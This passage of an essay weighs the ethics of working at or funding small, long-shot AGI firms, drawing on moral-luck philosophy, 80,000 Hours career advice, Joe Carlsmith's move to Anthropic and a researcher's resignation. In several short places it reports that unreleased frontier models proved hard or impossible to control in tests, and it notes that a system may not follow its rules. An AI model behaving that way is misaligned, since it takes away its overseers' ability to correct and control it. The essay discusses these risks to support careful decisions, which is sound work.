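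The case for blaming the firms equally is that they differed only in things their staff didn't control. Oxbow's researchers deserve no credit for their idea being false, because they didn't make it false. Placani argues that we can establish that someone acted wrongly and is culpable before anyone knows the result, because people have more control over their intentions than over the consequences of their actions. Her argument is about people who mean to do harm, but it seems to apply equally well to people who knowingly take an unjustified risk.

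Yet outcomes do seem to make some difference. Adams discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a rescuer who accidentally drops someone from a twelfth-storey window of a burning building. Everyone expects the rescuer to feel terrible, and not just in the way a bystander would. Adams thinks this is appropriate because people who take on a rescue should want very much to succeed, not merely to have tried. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré go further and argue that the outcomes of our voluntary actions help make us who we are, so others may hold us to account for them.

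Equal blame is also hard to limit to people who actually took the risk. If Oxbow's staff can't escape blame through luck, it is unclear why an equally reckless engineer should escape it because Oxbow happened to reject their application. Taken far enough, this reasoning would blame people for everything they would have done given the chance.

We can stop short of that by blaming people only for choices they actually made. The engineer whom Oxbow rejected may bear some blame for applying, but not for the work itself, which the researchers at both Oxbow and Millrace chose to do. The rescuer's case doesn't show that bad outcomes increase blame, because the rescuer did nothing wrong. Adams sets aside blame and punishment and asks how people should respond to what they have caused. The more convincing view is that the two firms deserve equal blame for what they decided, while Millrace's staff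 have far more to answer for afterwards.

In practice the blame would still be unequal, partly because people would know more about Millrace. After a billion deaths, investigators would read every message its founders had sent, whereas hardly anyone investigates the safety record of a startup that ran out of money.

### Failing to build the system and building it safely by luck

A third firm, Tarn, takes the same risks as Oxbow and Millrace, and it does build a superintelligence. Its staff have no good reason to think the system is safe. They switch it on anyway, and it turns out to be harmless.

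Oxbow and Tarn were lucky in different ways. When they started, each had a 2% chance of building a system that would add 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Leaving spillovers aside, each accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000. Once Tarn had finished its system, its directors made a second choice, which Oxbow's never faced, and accepted a risk of 1 in 20. Tarn's people therefore deserve more blame than Oxbow's, although neither firm hurt anyone.

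The first atomic test, in July 1945, was a real case of this kind. Häggström recounts that some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. It is now clear that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that. How much blame they deserve depends on the quality of their evidence, and it was much better than Tarn's.

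Oxbow's founder might say that Oxbow would never have switched on a system without proof that it was safe. If true, that counts in the founder's favour, because the firm would have been imposing a much smaller risk all along. The claim is more believable if Oxbow wrote down its conditions for switching on a system in advance and gave someone the power to enforce them. Otherwise, Oxbow shouldn't get credit for restraint merely because it failed, since its staff were trying every day to make it succeed.

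None of the three firms attempted to hurt anyone. Placani distinguishes intending danger from intending harm with the example of Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting. He means to increase the danger, but he would be devastated if a driver got hurt. A would-be murderer whose gun jams has failed at what he set out to do, whereas Oxbow would have failed by its own standards if its system had killed people. So it would be unfair to call a reckless AI researcher an attempted murderer.

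But not wishing to do harm isn't a full defence, as the man who plays roulette for toast shows. An engineer who thinks the work might kill everyone and takes the job for the salary is in a similar position, though the odds are much better and the work may also do some good. An engineer who has looked carefully at the evidence and reasonably believes that success would make the world safer isn't reckless, even if that belief is mistaken.

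### What is owed afterwards

Oxbow would probably owe nothing under the law. Adar and Perry (2022) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that a negligence claim requires actual harm, and that exposing someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk isn't enough, but they challenge this rule. McCarthy has suggested that existing compensation practices reflect a principle that people are liable for imposing risk as such. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend this principle against the objection that it conflicts with negligence law. The principle would be hard to apply to a risk of extinction, because paying everyone alive even one dollar would take $8 billion, and Oxbow has already run out of money.

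Adams takes a more practical view. People often have to take risks, and someone who takes one *owns* it, including any bad outcome, even if they did nothing wrong. He cites Honoré's example of a careful driver who hits a pedestrian who has darted into the road. The driver isn't to blame, but must stop, call an ambulance and give what help is possible. This duty extends the one the driver already had to protect other people.

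If Oxbow has left nothing behind, there is nobody to help, but its founders can seldom be sure of that on the day it closes. Its code may still be on a server that a creditor will sell, and its researchers may use what they learned in their next jobs. On Adams' view, people who were responsible for a danger while they ran the firm should make sure the danger doesn't outlast it. They could delete model weights that nobody should have, warn a buyer about problems they never solved, or tell other labs which precautions failed.

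Suppose Oxbow's research was permissible and careful, but one of its ideas later contributes to a disaster at another firm. *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm* (Burri, 2020) examines a similar problem. A conscientious driver's well-kept car goes out of control, and a pedestrian can survive only by killing the driver. Some philosophers think the driver has no right to object to being killed, because the driver, unlike the pedestrian, chose to do something with a known risk. They think a homeowner does have that right after flipping a light switch that, through a freak series of events, will kill a neighbour.

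Burri agrees that the two cases differ. People may drive only if they take certain precautions, so drivers know that they are doing something dangerous, whereas nobody has to take care when switching on a light. But she denies that choosing a known risk is enough to make it fair for the driver to suffer. Two investors might do the same research and buy similar shares, and one profit while the other loses. Their choices don't show that this result is fairer than the reverse.

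Burri thinks the driver's choice can justify making the driver bear the harm only in a society that meets five conditions. People must have equal opportunities, be able to reasonably avoid the risky activity, and know in advance that those who take part will bear the harm. There must also be independent moral reasons for this rule, and people must not all impose similar risks on one another. Some of these conditions hold for Oxbow's researchers, who could have worked elsewhere and whom the public wasn't exposing to similar risks. But nobody told them they would have to bear the harm from a disaster, and opportunities are far from equal. Burri suggests that liability probably depends on culpability instead, in which case Oxbow's careful researchers would not be liable for what another firm did with their idea.

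Burri's question about self-defence does not usefully apply to AI researchers. Hurting one would not remove the danger, and regulators and courts can stop a firm without hurting anyone.

Adams thinks insurance is a fair way to deal with ordinary accidents that result from permissible risks. Drivers pay in advance, so victims get help even if the driver is poor or blameless. Insurance could also cover an AI accident that does a billion dollars of damage, and a fund that every firm paid into would keep the whole cost from falling on the unluckiest one. It could not cover extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. Adams says that being ready to bear some of the cost when things go wrong helps make our freedom tolerable to the people it endangers. Oxbow's founders can't offer that for the worst outcome, so they have to meet any obligations they have to the rest of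 the world before the system exists.

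## Deciding whether to work at such a firm

Suppose Oxbow is still hiring. One recruit could guard its model weights against theft, which would probably lower the risk, while another could make its training runs cheaper, which would probably raise it. So the engineer with the offer should first consider what the job does, then whether it would be good for Oxbow to succeed, what else the engineer could do, whether a moral limit rules the job out, and what would be a good reason to leave.

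### What the job would do

80,000 Hours rewrote its advice on such jobs in 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more worried about frontier AI companies. The August version sorts jobs by their main effect. The last column of this table adapts the advice to a firm that will probably fail.

| Job | Advice in 2024 | At a firm like Oxbow |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Often among the best jobs for reducing risk | Does little good unless other labs can use the results |
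| Information security | Probably beneficial however responsible the company is | Useful if the firm has methods or weights worth stealing |
| Safety policy and governance | Often useful, but a company that shapes its own rules has a conflict of interest | Matters little until the firm has a dangerous model |
| Making models more powerful | Avoid, unless the company is a real force for good | Less harm through success, but ideas still spread |
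| Fundraising, communications, sales, recruitment, operations | Avoid, with the same exception | Money and hype can speed up the field even if the firm fails |

80,000 Hours sets a high bar for that exception, saying applicants should trust the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about its influence on the world. It thinks a rule against work that mainly speeds up AI is reasonable for now, though not always decisive. The text is over two years old and concerns frontier companies. It mentions SSI only in a footnote, as a newcomer that might become an industry leader.

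Job titles can mislead. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try for other roles instead. The engineer could ask what work the last person in the job did in a typical month, and who chose that work.

Advice that considers one job at a time can also miss effects on the whole field. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argues that the most ethically motivated people took such advice as permission to join companies, which left fewer academics to criticise the companies or advise governments.

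The 11 experts whom 80,000 Hours had earlier asked about capabilities jobs disagreed widely. Three came close to ruling such work out. One of them would accept only a firm that keeps its research closed and doesn't push the edge of capabilities, and otherwise advised "don't work". Another called it extremely irresponsible to speed up a "friendly" lab so that it reaches AGI first. At the other extreme, one expert thought that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, worry too much about speeding up capabilities. This expert said better safety research or useful experience can easily outweigh the harm one engineer does.

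Most of the other experts wanted to know more about the person and the project. One would tell people early in their careers to take a lab job if it suited them better than the alternatives, because their new skills would probably do more good than their work would do harm. A second agreed, but only for people who stay close to friends who worry about AI. This expert also thought joining to influence a lab makes sense only in a very senior post. A third would avoid work on the main bottlenecks to AGI, however much they could learn from it, unless it had a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards.

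The last of the 11 experts said the most about small firms. This expert thinks the danger depends mainly on whether the first two to five major labs trust one another enough to agree on rules, including ones that stop many smaller labs from doing something rash. The expert considers a capabilities job at a major lab worthwhile if the person can, without deception, lower by about 1% the lab's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too little, and 10% is more than enough. Nobody could measure such a reduction, but the example shows how much the expert values trust between major labs. Work at a small lab is "probably fine" if it doesn't advance the state of the art. Oxbow fails that test because it exists to advance the state of the art.

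### Whether the firm should succeed

An engineer who would be glad to see Oxbow succeed should count its poor odds as a drawback of the job. One who would be alarmed by its success needs a special reason to help. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a company by costly choices, such as large spending on safety, rather than by its staff's opinions. Most staff will be honest, but companies tend to hire people who already believe in them.

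The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through this question publicly when he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risk from AI. His new job was to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave.

Carlsmith is at least as worried about Anthropic's work as many of the company's critics are. He thinks the technology it is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't justify the danger, and the only viable excuse for trying is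 that someone else might build it anyway. He thinks governments and companies should stop everyone from building it until the science is much better.

Carlsmith still thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and support regulation. Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors would, and thinks these benefits outweigh its contribution to the AI race. He is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

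He also had reasons specific to the job, which suited his training and would let him see first-hand a process he had only written about from outside. He admits there is a good objection to the work itself, which is that a rule against taking over the world is easy to write, and most of the danger may come from a system that does not follow its rules.

Much of this defence doesn't apply to Oxbow. Most of the good deeds on Carlsmith's list require a company at the frontier, whose models other people want to learn about and whose views governments take seriously. If Oxbow stays far behind, its warnings and example will have little influence. Oxbow puts less pressure on rivals than Anthropic does, so it has less harm to make up for, but its employees can't justify their work with an argument that depends on their company having already reached the frontier.

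### Safety work at a firm that will probably fail

Suppose a safety researcher at any firm could lower the risk of catastrophe, given that firm's success, by 0.02 percentage points. At Oxbow, which has a 2% chance of success, the researcher would lower the overall risk by 4 in a million. At a large lab with a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, they would lower it by 60 in a million.

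A small firm can make up part of the difference because one person may have more influence there. The fourth person to join a firm of 11 may help decide what it publishes and who can stop a training run, while a new recruit at OpenAI may never meet the people who make those decisions. But the researcher would need 15 times as much influence at Oxbow as at OpenAI to do as much good. With ten times as much, they would lower the risk by 40 in a million.

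Publishing helps more than influence does, because its benefit doesn't depend on Oxbow succeeding. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and the researcher's published findings make it safer by only 0.001 percentage points, a twentieth of what they would achieve inside their own firm. That still lowers the risk by 8 in a million, twice as much as the private work at Oxbow. A safety researcher joining a firm that is unlikely to succeed should therefore ask for a written right to publish safety results, or at least to share them with other labs.

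Safety work can also help a dangerous project go further. One of the experts consulted by 80,000 Hours warned that even a pure gain in safety can do harm, if it hides evidence of a later problem or persuades a company to deploy a model that it would otherwise have thought too risky. Suppose a safety team cuts the danger of Oxbow's success from 5 points to 4. The team's work also reassures investors, who provide enough money to raise the chance of success from 2% to 3%. Before, success contributed

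$$0.02 \times 5 = 0.10 \text{ points},$$

and now it contributes

$$0.03 \times 4 = 0.12 \text{ points}.$$

The system is safer and the world is in more danger. The two effects cancel if the chance of success rises to 2.5%.

This problem is worse at a firm that will probably fail than at a leading lab. A reassuring safety report could easily raise Oxbow's chance of success by a quarter, because Oxbow needs money and has little else to show investors. For the same proportional increase, a lab with a 60% chance would have to reach 75%, and one team's reassurance is unlikely to achieve that. Before accepting a safety job at Oxbow, a researcher should find out whether the firm could go ahead without a safety team. If investors insist on one, the researcher's joining may be what allows the project to proceed, so it matters a great deal whether the team can refuse to approve the work.

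### Skills, pay and other jobs

If Oxbow fails, the engineer still keeps most of what they gained there, including the salary and the skills, and may also have contacts at other labs. Suppose the skills could lead to a safety job that the engineer couldn't get otherwise, and that this job would lower the risk by 10 in a million. The capabilities job at Oxbow adds 1.8 in a million, so taking it reduces risk on balance if the engineer has more than an 18% chance of eventually moving to the safety job.

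That figure is not demanding, but it is easy to overestimate the chance. One of the experts described people who stay in a comfortable capabilities job, keep getting promoted and never get around to safety. People who oppose all lab jobs add that anyone good enough for a leading lab to hire can probably do useful research elsewhere already. Skills also take time to pay off. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that the researcher, Jacob Coxon, told students they had about a year to contribute to technical work before AI took over its own improvement. If that is roughly right, three years of preparation at Oxbow will end too late.

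The engineer's other options therefore matter as much as Oxbow does. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, research nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, think tanks, universities, and companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier. Carlsmith thought that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. One critic replied that he already could, by campaigning for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and its competitors. Carlsmith's post barely discusses the alternatives he turned down, so readers can't judge whether any of them would have been better. The engineer knows their own alternatives and should compare them with Oxbow before the offer expires.

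### Whether a moral limit rules the job out

Carlsmith claims that he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, as a security engineer's might. Carlsmith relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition to judge whether that makes the job permissible. He knows safety researchers at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, and he thinks at least some of them are acting rightly.

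The claim is convincing for those researchers, who don't share the purpose that makes the company dangerous. It is much less convincing for someone who would make Oxbow's models more powerful, because that is exactly what Oxbow exists to do. For that person, the first approximation is almost exactly right. Critics would say that Carlsmith's own job is less separate than he thinks, since a better-behaved Claude is also a better product.

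One reader said Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for not joining the company, yet he joins it. Another replied that Carlsmith had just weighed the objections and replies differently. His position is consistent, but it depends on the good the company does outweighing a risk he thinks no company should be able to impose.

Some people in AI safety tell every engineer who asks to stay away from any organisation that is trying to build AGI. Their main premise is that such labs chiefly produce more powerful AI, and that none of them is on course to make superintelligence safe. They expect commercial pressure to bend safety work towards whatever helps the next product, or gives the company an excuse to continue. They also reject three common reasons for joining:

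- An insider could raise the alarm. But labs will reserve the most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and no single piece of evidence may be clear enough to convince outsiders.
- An insider could change the company's direction. That would mean gaining power in an organisation committed to speed without coming to share its outlook, and then surviving the backlash.
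- A careful person is better than the alternative. But the careful person may also be better at the work, and it is uncomfortable to hope that humanity survives because one's own code is mediocre.

The first two replies are strong for a new recruit at OpenAI but weaker for one at a firm of 11 people, where nearly everyone knows what is happening and one objection can stop a meeting. The claim that safety work merely excuses further progress is too sweeping. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and that Anthropic's said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both companies are describing themselves, but a company that delays its work for these reasons at least gives something up.

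For an engineer who believes that nobody may impose this risk without consent, core capabilities work at Oxbow is very hard to defend, whatever the firm's chances of success. Oxbow's probable failure doesn't change what the engineer would be trying to do every day. Without contradicting that belief, the engineer could still do security work, or safety work that could stop the project, and could disagree honestly with someone who thinks that superintelligence would save more lives than it endangers.

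### Choosing as if similar people will choose alike

Many engineers have similar beliefs, read the same arguments and face the same kind of job offer. If they all reason alike, they will probably all reach the same answer. Under some theories of rational choice, each engineer should therefore choose as if deciding for the whole group, even though a single refusal may seem to achieve little because Oxbow can hire someone else.

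Suppose 100 of Oxbow's 330 posts would go to worried engineers of this kind. If one refuses, other candidates do 56% of the work that engineer would have done. If all 100 refuse, the best of the other candidates are refusing too, so perhaps only 20% of the work gets done. The net share rises from 44% to 80%, and each engineer's contribution to the risk rises from 1.8 to 3.3 in a million. Together the refusals would lower the risk by about 330 in a million. Considering the group removes much of the comfort of being replaceable, though it doesn't turn a harmless job into a harmful one.

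Carlsmith considers whether an AI company should choose as if it were choosing for all its competitors. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none raced. If Anthropic should choose in this way, perhaps it should stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors have made clear they would continue regardless. Their decisions don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as settling theirs.

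That is a good reply for a company, but a weaker one for an engineer. A founder who would race regardless still needs staff, and the staff may reason like one another even if the founders don't. Grayson reports Coxon's claim that the labs talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If Coxon is even partly right, employees together have a good deal of power.

The same reasoning also implies that people shouldn't refuse every job at such firms. If everyone who was worried turned down safety and security jobs as well, only people who see no danger would be left to do them. It would be better for worried people to refuse capabilities work at reckless firms but take protective jobs that have real authority.

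### How judgement goes wrong

One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours has noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to think, or come to think, that making AI safe will be fairly easy. The expert suspects this comes from wishful thinking and a desire to fit in. Another expert would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn, made friends there, and ended up calling the risk overblown without hearing an argument they would have accepted at the start.

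People can also change their minds for good reasons, and critics of AI companies have friends and reputations that make it awkward to become less worried. So a change of mind is a warning sign only when the person can't say which argument or result caused it. The engineer could write down their estimates of Oxbow's chance of success and of the danger if it succeeds, then make new estimates six months later before looking at the old ones.

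Shares in the company create a more obvious problem, because they can make the job hardest to leave when there is most reason to leave it. Suppose the engineer owns 0.01% of Oxbow, a stake worth $1 million while investors put the chance of success at 2%. If the first big experiment works and the chance of success rises to 20%, the stake will be worth $10 million, and the engineer's contribution to the risk will have risen from 1.8 to about 14 in a million.

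Several people criticised Carlsmith for planning to accept shares in Anthropic. They thought someone who helps to judge a model's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real but decided to accept the shares for now. He cited donations, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects, and promised to keep reconsidering. An Anthropic employee who also holds shares reported almost never noticing their influence when arguing for commercially costly choices. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

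The job can change gradually. A safety researcher helps with a product launch because the team is short of people, does it well, and gets asked again. No single request is worth an argument, but after a year the researcher may be doing work they would have refused at the interview. Keeping a monthly record of how they spend their hours would help them notice this sooner than relying on their impression.

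Some of these problems are worse at small firms. In a team of 11, the engineer's colleagues may also be their closest friends, and leaving could cause the company to fail. 80,000 Hours advises people to have friends outside work and keep some money that isn't tied to their employer.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He worked on pretraining, the stage where a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He found the company's safety efforts sincere, but concluded that no firm could build AGI responsibly without government action or an industry-wide slowdown.

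He resigned that September after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he left because he expected competition to force it to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also rejected the argument that companies must keep accelerating because their competitors will (Nairametrics, 2026, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*). That argument is close to the only justification for building superintelligence that Carlsmith considers viable.

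Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thinks the two judged the same reasoning differently, with Hubinger finding it good enough to keep working under and Coxon not. Their jobs may explain their choices as much as their judgement does. Coxon was making models more capable, while Hubinger leads the research on making them safe, so someone could consistently think that both chose correctly.

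Coxon isn't sure that he was right to leave. At Stanford in November he said that he might have done more good by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He has kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money". He accepted that giving them up would make his warnings more credible, but said that he liked the money. His case shows that shares needn't stop someone from resigning, although he gave up only the ones he didn't yet own.

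The resignation had far more effect than the loss of one researcher's work could have. The announcement drew more than 115 million views in about two days, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down. Coxon still felt in November that he was "shouting into the wind". An engineer who left Oxbow could not expect anything like that attention. Their departure would matter mainly through the work they stopped doing and any colleagues who followed them out.

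### Writing down when to leave

Before joining Oxbow, the engineer should decide what would make them leave, because leaving will be harder once they have shares, friends and a half-finished project there. If they join partly because Oxbow will probably fail, they must treat signs that the research is succeeding as a reason to reconsider. Otherwise, the likely failure was never really part of their justification.

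The November report on Anthropic and OpenAI shows why the conditions need to be set carefully. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release them. Some wanted to stop training new models, others wanted to keep the strongest ones for internal use, and several feared that executives would put profits first. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A promise to resign if the company releases something dangerous would not cover this situation, because the models had not been released.

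For a capabilities engineer at Oxbow, the conditions might be these:

- Oxbow builds a model that its staff can't reliably control in tests, and then makes it more powerful or uses it for research anyway.
- The engineer's own estimate of Oxbow's chance of success passes 5%, and the firm still has no written rules for when to switch a system on.
- Oxbow publishes its training method or releases its weights after telling recruits that it wouldn't.
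- Managers take away the safety team's power to delay a training run.
- For three months, more than half of the engineer's time goes on work they would have refused at the interview.
- A larger lab hires the whole team, and the engineer would have turned down a job there.

A safety researcher needs a different list of conditions for leaving, one that concerns their authority. They might leave if Oxbow twice ignores a failed test, refuses them access to its strongest model, or forbids them to share a serious safety finding with other labs. They shouldn't promise to leave as soon as a dangerous model appears, because that is when their job of controlling such models matters most.

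Any list of conditions for quitting will turn out to be wrong somewhere, so the engineer may have good reason to change it. They should do so on two fixed dates a year, not in the week when one of the conditions is met. A friend outside the industry could keep a copy and ask about it. Having six months' living expenses saved would make it easier to quit as promised.

The engineer should also check the contract. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreements. Before signing anything, the engineer should ask Oxbow to confirm in writing that people who leave may say why.

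## Deciding whether to fund such a firm

An engineer who regrets joining Oxbow can resign and stop contributing, but when an investor who regrets funding it sells the shares, Oxbow keeps the money. A funder therefore makes most of their contribution when they pay, and the size of that contribution depends on who receives the money.

### Four kinds of funding

| Type of funding | New money for the firm | Would others have supplied it? | Influence it buys |
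|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | All of it | Often not, since donors expect no profit | Whatever the donor negotiates, sometimes a board seat |
| Early investment | All of it, and a large part of what the firm has | Probably, for famous founders; perhaps not for unknown ones with an odd idea | Often considerable at first, then less as the firm grows |
| Later round | All of it, but a small part of the total | Almost always | Little, unless the investor also supplies chips or customers |
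| Shares bought from another holder | None | The firm receives nothing to replace | A vote at most |

Buying shares from an existing holder still has some effect. Demand raises the price, which lets the firm raise the same amount by selling fewer shares and makes its pay offers more attractive. The buyer also helps to fund whatever the seller does with the cash, such as investing in another neolab or donating to safety research.

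Investors often defend funding such a firm with two claims that weaken each other: that the firm would have found the money anyway, and that their money gives them influence over it. A founder with ten eager investors has little reason to accept conditions from any of them. An investor can demand a lot when the firm badly needs the money, but then the investment is enabling the work. The main exception is an investor whose reputation the firm wants, but that investor is endorsing the firm as well as funding it.

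### Anthropic's flotation and a neolab's first round

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold another 24 million, with none of the money from those going to the company. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as WGCU reported in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The new shares and the private sale come to about $105 billion.

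That left the company with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Someone who bought $1 million of new shares supplied about 1/230,000 of that cash. Anthropic disclosed in its November securities filing that it had computing commitments of about $895 billion, half of them due before December 2030, and revenue of $17 billion for the latest quarter (The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). At those rates, $1 million covers about five minutes of the commitments, and customers pay Anthropic that much every eight minutes.

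Even one part in 230,000 overstates what a single buyer did. About half of the institutions that applied for shares got none, so if one buyer had dropped out, another would have taken its shares. Anthropic also probably wasn't short of cash. TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that by the end of June the company had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion. The filing instead describes a shortage of computing power, with customers wanting more than Anthropic could supply. More cash does help it sign long contracts for chips, though.

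Investors traded $86 billion of Anthropic's shares on the first day of trading, more than the public offering had raised, and none of that money went to the company. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell more new shares for the foreseeable future, so anyone who buys now is almost certainly buying from another shareholder.

An investment of $1 million makes up a much larger share of a neolab's first round. It was 1/180 of the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised with 11 employees, and 1/124 of Anthropic's first round in 2021.

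Suppose Anthropic adds a full percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the risk is proportional to its cash, and other buyers would have supplied 99% of what one buyer paid. A $1 million purchase of new shares then adds about 0.0004 in a million. Now suppose Oxbow raises $1 billion in all, and other investors would have supplied 80% of any one investor's money. Then $1 million adds

$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times \frac{1}{725} \approx 0.28 \text{ in a million},$$

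over 600 times as much, although Oxbow as a whole is much the less dangerous firm. For engineers the comparison came out the other way, with a job at Oxbow adding less risk than an average position in the field. Money differs from research because a large firm can replace one investor far more easily than one good researcher.

People who think Anthropic makes the world safer should likewise conclude that one more shareholder does almost no good.

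### A fund full of long shots

An investor with shares only in Oxbow can truthfully say that the investment will probably come to nothing. A fund that backs 20 such firms can't say that about the fund. If each firm has an independent 5% chance of building the system it set out to build, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The fund depends on the chance that one firm will succeed. Suppose it invests $10 million in each of 20 firms, 19 return nothing, and one returns 50 times the investment. The fund has turned $200 million into $500 million. Its managers chose each firm because it might be the one that succeeds, and they raised their clients' money by promising to look for such a firm. If they tell clients to expect a winner and critics to expect failure, they are using two sets of odds, as Oxbow's founder did.

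If a firm's success would add 5 points to the risk, each firm alone adds an expected 0.25 points. Together, the fund's firms add about 3.2 points if only the first success matters, or 5 points if every success adds its own 5.

A 5% chance of winning is generous for a neolab. At the earlier estimate of 0.13% for an average neolab, the chance that one of the 20 wins is about 2.6%, which adds 0.13 points of risk. But if spillovers from each firm's failure add as much risk as Oxbow's do, the 20 firms add another 0.76 points. Some of this is probably double counting, since several firms may spread the same idea. Even so, when a fund backs firms this unlikely to win, most of the danger could come from the ones that fail.

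The 64% also depends on the firms' chances being independent. If all 20 need the same idea to be right, and it has a 5% chance, then the chance of any success is 5%. Fund managers try to avoid that position because their clients could lose everything, so they spread the money over different methods. This makes at least one success more likely, which increases the danger to everyone else if success is dangerous.

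A fund can still argue that other investors would have backed most of its firms. If they would have supplied 80% of the money, the fund's share of the 3.2 points falls to about 0.6. But venture capitalists often say that they back founders whom everyone else overlooked, and a fund that is right about this can't make that argument.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a project is harmful and ten funders consider it separately. Each is careful, and has only a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. But the project needs just one of them, so the chance that it gets its money is

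$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member determines what happens, and that person is often the one who has made a mistake, even if everyone means well. Mechanize, for example, needed only a few backers, whatever everyone else in AI safety thought of its plan.

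The obvious remedy is to require several funders to agree, but this can also block good projects, especially unusual ones whose value is hard to see. In this table, each funder has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project and a 30% chance of approving a good but unusual one.

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
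| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

Requiring a second approval blocks more than half of the bad grants and about an eighth of the good ones. Requiring a majority blocks nearly all grants. The best rule depends on how harmful the bad projects are. For a firm that might cause a catastrophe, requiring a third approval could be justified even though it would block some good projects.

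Bostrom and his co-authors also discuss remedies that need no formal vote. Funders can share their evidence before deciding, or a funder can consider what being the only one in favour implies about the project. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful. Given the approval rates above, a funder who likes it should put the chance that it is good at 75%. If the funder then learns that the nine others assessed the project and rejected it, the funder should lower that estimate to 24%. The funder should lower it much less if the others refused because they saw no profit in the project, since that is weak evidence about safety. However, funders who talk too early may all adopt the first speaker's mistake.

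The curse also limits the defence that somebody else would have paid. If one of the ten funders refuses a harmful project before the others have decided, there is a 39% chance that none of the other nine approves it. A funder who already knows that the other nine have refused can't use the defence at all.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for analysis of future policy problems.

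Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI, not on what OpenAI would do with the money. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI, research that advanced the state of the art, and top researchers. If such AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought plans for more than ten years ahead were very unreliable, so a close relationship with OpenAI would be more useful than any particular line of research.

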